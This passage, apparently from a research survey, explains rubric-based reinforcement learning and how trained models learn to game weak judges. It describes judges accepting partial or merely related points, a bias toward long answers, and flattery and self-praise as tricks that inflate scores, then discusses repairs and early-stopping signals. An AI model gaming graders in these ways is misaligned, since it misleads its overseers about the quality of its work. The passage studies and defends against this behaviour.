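Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on four sets of long-answer tasks from 53.9 to 65.6. People had written or checked the rubrics for these tests, so the gain wasn't limited to the rubrics used in training. Shorter experiments started from an earlier version that scored 54.7. Training with one general rubric for all questions brought the score to 54.8, rubrics written from a model's memory brought it to 55.6, and rubrics written after a search brought it to 56.7. Updating the rubrics during training added up to two more points.

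### Passing the checklist without a better answer

A model can learn to satisfy a judge without meeting the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they had a panel of three stronger models check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, and measured how many the panel unanimously rejected.

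With GPT-4o-mini, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The 53,447 errors fell into three groups of similar size, which would look like this for the contract:

- The judge accepts part of a criterion. It should require both the notice period and the time needed to find a replacement, but the summary gives only the notice period.
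- The judge fills in something that the summary only hints at. It treats "The contract contains termination terms" as a report of the thirty days.
- The judge accepts a related point. The summary describes the buyer's right to end the contract, while the criterion concerns the supplier's.

Splitting a two-part criterion in two should prevent many errors of the first kind. The others require a better judge.

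A better judge can't fix a poor rubric. In the medical experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

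The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% concerned correctness or things to avoid. Answers became longer and contained more false claims. Human readers might have valued the extra material more than the panel did, since no people made the overall comparisons, but few would want the additional false claims.

Long documents make this imbalance hard to avoid. A judge with a rubric can tell that summary A omits clause 41 by reading only the summary, but has to go back to the contract to apply the criterion "Includes an obligation that isn't in the contract". A rubric therefore makes completeness easier to check than faithfulness, whereas completeness is usually the harder of the two. A developer can add a separate faithfulness check, such as LongReward's.

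The judge also still has to read the answers. Reports from the Gemini system that Sharma and colleagues tested averaged about 12,000 tokens, and each report had to be checked against about 26 criteria. For two of the three systems, longer reports tended to score higher (correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28). Sharma and colleagues think this is mostly because longer reports cover more, but they can't rule out a bias towards length. Other known tricks for raising scores include flattery and self-praise, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

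### Proposed repairs

Shao and colleagues use negative criteria for faults that appear during training. For example, if the model starts copying long passages, which makes its citations look accurate, the rubric writer can add a penalty for copying. This works only for faults that the writer notices.

Yang and colleagues instead leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. The judge scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are comparable. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers on separate tests. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that ResearchQA, the science test, has about 7.5 criteria per question, many taken from survey papers. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter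 model.

| Criteria used at each step | Medicine, best score | Medicine, late average | Science, best score | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

With the full rubrics, the medical score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. By the end of the science training, every answer reached the length limit. Leaving out some criteria made the decline smaller but hardly changed the peak, so stopping training with the full rubrics at its best point would have worked better than continuing with reduced ones.

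To find that point, a developer needs a signal other than the training judge, but the stronger judge cost 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. When this likelihood stops rising, the model has probably stopped learning to meet the criteria without being shown them. In four training runs, the measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.

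### Criteria that nobody listed

These repairs help little if the rubric's writer overlooks something important. If a model writes the contract rubric and treats clause 41 as a minor detail, summary A can earn full marks, and so can every later summary with the same gap.

Comparing new answers, as Shao and colleagues do, can reveal a missing criterion if at least one answer covers it. If each of eight summaries has an independent 10% chance of mentioning clause 41, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The rubric writer still has to recognise that the clause matters.

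Criteria can also come from expert work on similar documents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, argue that a checklist for a single task can miss the overall structure of a good analysis. They derived criteria for 99 types of financial research from 3,079 expert reports in Chinese. Two automatic judging systems that applied the criteria agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.71, although this doesn't show that experts would agree with either. A developer could derive criteria in the same way from lawyers' summaries of other supply contracts. Most of these probably cover termination, so the criteria would include clause 41 even if the rubric's writer forgot it, but they would miss a clause found only in this contract.

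People who know the document can find some of the remaining gaps by comparing summaries. If the lawyer prefers a summary that scores lower on the rubric, the rubric may be missing a criterion or giving one the wrong weight. Mahmoud and colleagues mention existing methods that revise rubrics from comparisons during training. Once the lawyer has corrected the rubric, a model can rescore all the earlier summaries without anyone rereading the contract.
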